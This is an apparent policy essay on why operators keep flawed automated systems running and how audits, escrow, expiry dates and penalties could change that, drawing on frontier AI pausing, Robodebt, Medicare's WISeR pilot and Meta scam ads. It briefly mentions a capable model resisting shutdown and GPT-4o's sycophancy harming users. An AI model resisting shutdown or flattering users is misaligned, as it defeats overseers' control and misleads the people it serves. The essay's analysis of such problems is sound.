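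Under the plan Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, the government could block a company's internal training runs as well as public releases, but only through a defined process that prevented arbitrary or secret decisions. A qualified agency would stop models that reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. Evaluators would have much the same access as employees, and Parekh compares them to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside banks.

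Such an agency would be more independent than anyone who can now stop a frontier model, but it would have little role in most of the cases in this field so far. Sycophancy in GPT-4o and scam ads on Facebook caused harm without any dangerous new capability, and the Medicare formula is not a frontier model. To catch flaws like these, an agency would also need triggers based on errors, complaints and income.

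Some people object to the proposals because of who is making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Rules that slow everyone down could protect its lead. That is a reason not to let Anthropic write the rules alone, but it does not make outside inspection a worse idea. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside the company have responded coolly to the proposals.

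### What companies have promised

Microsoft's 2026 draft code of conduct would require its models to accept being shut down, which addresses the technical danger that a capable model might resist. The code doesn't give anyone outside Microsoft the authority to order a shutdown, and a model that accepts shutdown will still run for as long as its owner wants.

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" that commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". A board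 can overrule a chief executive, but it answers to shareholders, who gain when a profitable system stays on.

Anthropic has made the most specific commitment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with rivals. Amodei had already argued that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

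Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so the company voluntarily gave up some time against its competitors. But a delay before training takes nothing away from existing customers, and withdrawing a model that already earns money would be a harder test of the company's willingness to stop.

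### Rivals that keep going

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a 12-week lead would lose half of it by pausing alone for six weeks, but would keep all of it if its rival paused for the same time. A company may therefore support a law that requires a pause it would be unwilling to make alone. Amodei had made a similar point about commercial incentives in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

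Withdrawing a model may not reduce the risk to the public, and can even increase it, if customers leave a cautious developer for a careless one. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that developers pause together. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would resume only after studying the problem and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

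This would spread the lost income more evenly, but each company would still gain by resuming early or by reporting that its own model had passed, so the scheme needs someone to check compliance. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, and its leaders later called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. Parekh points out that they did not say who would enforce those limits.

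Amodei considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That argument is about AI progress in general and is much weaker against withdrawing one flawed product. Meta would not fall behind China by rejecting more scam ads, though it might lose some advertisers to other platforms.

Competition also doesn't excuse a welfare agency for keeping a flawed system running. Nobody else was competing to collect Australia's social security debts, so the government could have stopped Robodebt without losing business to a rival.

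## Removing the gain from a flawed system

Changing who gets the money from a flawed system could make its operator less determined to keep it running. Research on American policing suggests that people enforce the law differently when they can keep the proceeds.

### What police do when they keep the money

Civil asset forfeiture lets American police take property that they connect with a crime, often without a conviction. Some states let police keep more of the proceeds than other states do. In *To Serve and Collect*, Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok (2019) combined these differences with data on local budget deficits from a national sample. If two cities have the same deficit but only one can keep what its police seize, the need for money should change policing mainly in that city.

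The results fit this prediction. *To Serve and Collect* reports that where officials could keep forfeiture revenue more easily, larger deficits were associated with more arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs, drunk driving and prostitution, and with more seizures of property. Local revenue from fines and forfeitures also rose faster with drug arrests than with arrests for violent crime.

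States with generous forfeiture rules may differ in other ways, such as having harsher drug policies, but harsher policies alone would not make arrests rise and fall with a city's deficit. A more important limit is that the study does not separate wrongful arrests from others, so it shows that money affects whom the police pursue but not how many of those people were innocent.

Pursuing revenue may also leave police less time for other work. In *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service*, Goldstein, Sances and You (2020) found that police solve violent crimes at significantly lower rates in cities that get a larger share of their revenue from fees. Poverty could explain this if poor cities both depend more on fees and have crimes that are harder to solve. The researchers tried to rule this out with several methods, including one that used only differences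 in fee revenue that should be unrelated to how hard the crimes are to solve. The result held, but they inferred rather than observed that city governments pressured police to raise revenue.

Officials who decide how many cases the software flags may respond to a deficit. The Dutch benefits service ordered 2,000 extra checks when it was about to miss its target.

### Keeping the money out of the budget

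In escrow, a third party holds disputed money until the dispute is over. Michigan could have put its fraud penalties in escrow until claimants had exhausted their appeals. Legislators could not have spent the money on job training in the meantime, and the state would have had to pay any refunds from it before using it for anything else.

Escrow helps only people who appeal. After the appeal deadline, the escrow agent would still give the hypothetical agency $240,000 a month that it was not owed. To prevent this, an auditor would have to check a random sample of demands before the money was released and hold back a matching share for those found false. Agencies would object to waiting for money that most people did owe, but at 5% interest, holding $1 million for six months costs $25,000, about a tenth of what the agency wrongly keeps each month.

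Sending the money to a fund that the operator cannot spend removes the operator's income, whereas escrow only delays it. If a state pooled all its cities' fines and divided them among the cities by population, a city with 1% of the people would get back only $1 of every extra $100 it collected. In *A Proposal to End Regressive Taxation through Law Enforcement*, Makowsky (2019) regards income from fines as a tax that falls most heavily on the poor. Michigan moved toward removing the gain in 2017, when it directed part of its penalties to the fund that pays benefits.

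An agency that keeps none of the money it recovers may stop looking for real fraud. Before MiDAS, Michigan had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. A legislature can address this by paying for investigators from the general budget and judging them by how many of their findings survive an audit. Putting recovered money in a separate fund would have done little about Robodebt, though, because the Australian government both ran the scheme and controlled the treasury.

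For Robodebt, it would have been more useful to forbid the government from booking savings until an auditor had measured the error rate. Even a small audit during the pilot would have exposed the errors before the budget depended on the savings.

The invented agency could have an auditor check 200 demands chosen at random. If 60 were false, the estimated error rate would be 30%, plus or minus about six percentage points. At two hours a case, the audit would take 400 hours and cost about $19,200 at the agency's wages. The sample must include people who paid without complaint, because appeal statistics don't include them.

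Finance ministries could publish forecasts of a system's savings without letting anyone spend the money before it has been saved. They would argue that they need the forecasts because useful reforms would otherwise look like pure expense and never get funded. Under this rule, the savings from a good system would become available a year or so later than its supporters wanted, but cancelling a bad system would not cause a budget shortfall.

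A refund reserve helps once a system is running. If all its genuine debtors pay, the invented agency keeps $940,000 a month, of which $240,000 comes from false debts. If it set aside about 26% of the total each month, it would have $5.76 million after two years, enough to repay everyone who paid a false debt. In the Dutch dispute over unemployment benefit fines, setting aside a quarter of the €40 million in fines would have covered the €10 million cost of correcting them. The minister could not have cited a budget shortfall as a reason to refuse a full review.

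Officials may fear that a reserve looks like an admission of guilt. This would matter less if a law required one for every automated system that collects money, with an outside auditor setting the percentage. A large balance would tempt legislators, as Michigan's penalty account did, so the law would have to prevent them from spending it on anything else.

### Paying vendors and being able to leave them

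Robodebt's debt collectors worked on commission. A flat fee would have given them less reason to pursue people who owed nothing, but it would not have stopped the scheme.

A vendor on a flat fee has little reason to do good work, and one that earns a fee per case has a reason to rush. The agency can add a bonus based on an audited sample of cases, as long as the auditors count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals alike.

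The contract should also give the agency the right to cancel at a known price, a complete copy of its records in a format other software can read, and the vendor's help during the changeover. Such terms might have spared Indiana its long court fight over an automated benefits system and made Michigan less dependent on its vendor. Vendors will charge more for a contract that is easy to cancel, but an agency that refuses to pay the difference may face a much larger bill when it has to replace a system it cannot read.

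### Making supporters argue for renewal

Most systems keep running if nobody acts, which favours whoever gains from them. An expiry date reverses this, because the system ends unless the legislature votes to renew it.

Robodebt resumed after its 2017 pause without a vote in Parliament. If its authority had been due to expire that year, ministers would have had to defend the scheme in public and explain its legal basis.

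Renewal can become a formality. Olson's theory also predicts that a vendor will send lobbyists to the hearing while most of the people its system harmed stay home. Legislators could reduce that advantage by refusing to vote until they have an independent audit of the error rate. They also need a fallback ready before the renewal date, or supporters can win renewal just by pointing to the disruption that shutting down the system would cause.

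### Making an error cost more than it earns

If an operator gains *G* from an error and has a probability *p* of having to pay for it, the error is profitable on average unless the payment exceeds *G*/*p*. In the invented agency each false demand brings in $1,000, and 20% of the victims win an appeal:

$1,000 ÷ 0.20 = $5,000

A $1,000 refund is therefore far too small, and each successful appeal would have to cost the agency more than $4,000 on top of it. Australia's refunds and settlements come to nearly 1.9 times what Robodebt unlawfully recovered. The prospect of paying that much would have deterred an operator interested only in money if it had thought the chance of having to pay was above about 53%.

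Meta's decision to verify its advertisers in Taiwan, where it expected fines to exceed its profits, suggests that large penalties can work.

A larger penalty also gives an operator more reason to hide its errors. A discount for confessing can offset this. Suppose an operator that reports its own error repays only what it gained, while one that gets caught pays six times that amount. With a 20% chance of getting caught, hiding the error costs 1.2 times the gain on average, so confessing is cheaper.

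Governments are harder to deter than companies, because taxpayers pay and the officials responsible may have left. Charging the department's own budget would get its managers' attention, but it could also reduce services for the people the system harmed.

### Compensating people who would lose

Some people who lose out when a system stops did nothing wrong, such as Michigan's trainees or Medicare Advantage members with dental cover. A government can weaken their opposition by temporarily replacing what they lose.

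It is better to fix the flaw at once and phase out the money people gained from it. In the invented example, a hospital depends on $2.88 million a year from false demands. The agency could stop sending them while the treasury paid the hospital the full amount for one year and half for the next, at a total cost of $4.32 million. Medicare instead phased in its revised risk model, so the overpayments continued for two more years.

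Taxpayers may resent paying for the same mistake twice, and future beneficiaries may hold out for a similar deal. The government can limit both problems by excluding the operator and its vendors from the deal and fixing the end date in law. The hospital's patients would still be worse off in the third year, but its managers would have had two years to find other funding.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

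Most of these measures can be tested against a new system. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, in which a doctor gets approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A technology company in each state uses AI to help review the requests. Doctors can treat a patient without prior approval, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

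The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the payment for each request that a company refuses:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − 2025 denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area. The denial rate removes savings that Medicare's regular contractors were already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score for such things as accuracy and speed. If the benchmark is $2,000 and the 2025 denial rate was 10%, a company with a good score receives:

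2,000 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $450

With the worst score it receives $405. It receives nothing for an approval.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits the companies' decisions. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense. The company can earn only one payment per patient for a service, and it loses that payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS can also withhold payments from a company that performs badly or remove it from the pilot.

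The pilot also has a form of escrow. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before it settles the accounts, and it takes money back if a patient later wins an appeal. But CMS may advance half of the expected payment about two months after the quarter ends. And if a doctor waits more than 120 days before trying again, her request counts as new under the guide, so the company can still be paid for the earlier refusal.

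A company that wrongly refuses a request risks only its fee and the cost of further reviews. If each wrongful refusal is worth $450 to the company, and doctors or patients get one in five overturned, the company keeps $1,800 from the other four. CMS would have to charge it $1,800 for each overturned refusal to cancel that gain.

### The first months of WISeR

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in October 2026. They compared how often traditional Medicare patients used the targeted services in the six states and elsewhere, over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include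 but left out did not decline, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned how to get requests approved, or the companies may have fixed early faults. The study could not establish whether the patients who went without treatment had needed it.

In Texas, the companies' systems initially approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the rate to 84%, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by AASM, an association of sleep doctors. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests the systems had not approved. The final rate is below the 92% for Medicare Advantage, which is not surprising because CMS chose these services because it thought they were prone to waste.

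The digital-rights group EFF sued for CMS's records and found that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS itself questioned Virtix's "denial patterns" in a letter. CMS also threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, whose website for requests was late.

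The rushed launch explains the backlogs better than the payment formula does, because a company earns nothing by leaving a request unanswered. Innovaccer even told CMS that it would approve everything until its software was ready, although the formula pays nothing for approvals. The formula is more likely to influence how companies treat borderline cases, but only an audit of individual decisions could show whether it does.

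### The dispute over WISeR

Supporters point out that doctors have a financial interest too, since traditional Medicare pays them for each service. CMS (2025) cites a MedPAC estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit, and warns that some of them can injure patients. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that spending on skin substitutes ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma. Differences in illness are unlikely to explain a gap that large, but differences in price explain part of it, and refusing unnecessary treatments does not lower the price of necessary ones.

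Critics stress the burden on patients who do qualify. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road to get one back injection because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

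WISeR may target real waste and still use a poor method of paying its reviewers. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that CMS pays its regular contractors for what their reviews cost them. CMS could pay the WISeR companies the same way, with a bonus for accuracy. It would then have to pay even if the reviews saved nothing, which the present formula avoids, but it could test whether the technology works without giving the companies a reason to refuse treatment.

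CMS plans to exempt doctors who make at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) warns that few doctors will qualify soon if approval rates resemble the early ones in Texas. The companies assess who qualifies, and they can lower the threshold but not raise it. An independent assessor would be safer, because the companies can no longer earn fees by refusing a doctor's requests once that doctor is exempt.

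The WISeR pilot runs until 31 December 2031 unless its opponents find the votes to stop it sooner. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a repeal (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A Republican-led House committee had approved a spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. If the pilot had needed renewal each year, the same deadlock would have ended it. A yearly renewal requirement would suit the pilot's critics, but it could also end a useful pilot before anyone knew whether it worked.

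The temporary law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. CMS has said it may add more services, regions and companies, and with each addition more people would lose if the pilot stops.

### Commercial AI

These measures suit commercial AI best where a company is paid separately for each error, as Meta is for each scam ad on Facebook. Regulators could require Meta to hold a new advertiser's payments for 60 days and give the money to the victims if the ads prove fraudulent. Honest advertisers would lose nothing, since they would have paid for their ads anyway.

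If Meta had to surrender only the income from scams it had identified, it would keep more money by identifying fewer. To prevent that, outside auditors would have to estimate the share of scams from a random sample of ads and charge Meta for the whole share. Meta and the auditors would dispute what counts as a scam, since each percentage point of Meta's 2024 revenue is worth about $1.6 billion a year.

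The income from a chatbot's flattery is much harder to separate from the rest. A ChatGPT subscriber pays $20 a month whether or not the model flatters her, so there is no separate payment to put in escrow. OpenAI could instead apply the rule about booked savings to its growth figures, and not count higher use after an update as a success until it had tested the update for sycophancy. The company would learn more by asking people a month later whether the advice had helped than by counting return visits.

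An expiry date would fit chatbots fairly well. If OpenAI had said at GPT-4o's launch that the model would run for two years, users could have planned for its retirement instead of getting 15 days' notice. But a company can extend its own deadline when customers complain, and attached users have a strong reason to complain.

Liability works poorly where cause is hard to prove. If families can win only one in 20 valid cases over a chatbot's harm, then under the formula, damages must exceed 20 times the company's gain from each case. Damages that high might lead companies to end every conversation about suicide, including the kind that Brandon Estrella says saved his life.

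GPT-4o's most attached users would have been even harder to compensate, because their loss was not financial and a few free months of ChatGPT would not have made up for it. Keeping the model available to existing subscribers until a fixed date would have given them time to adjust, but with some risk to the most vulnerable.
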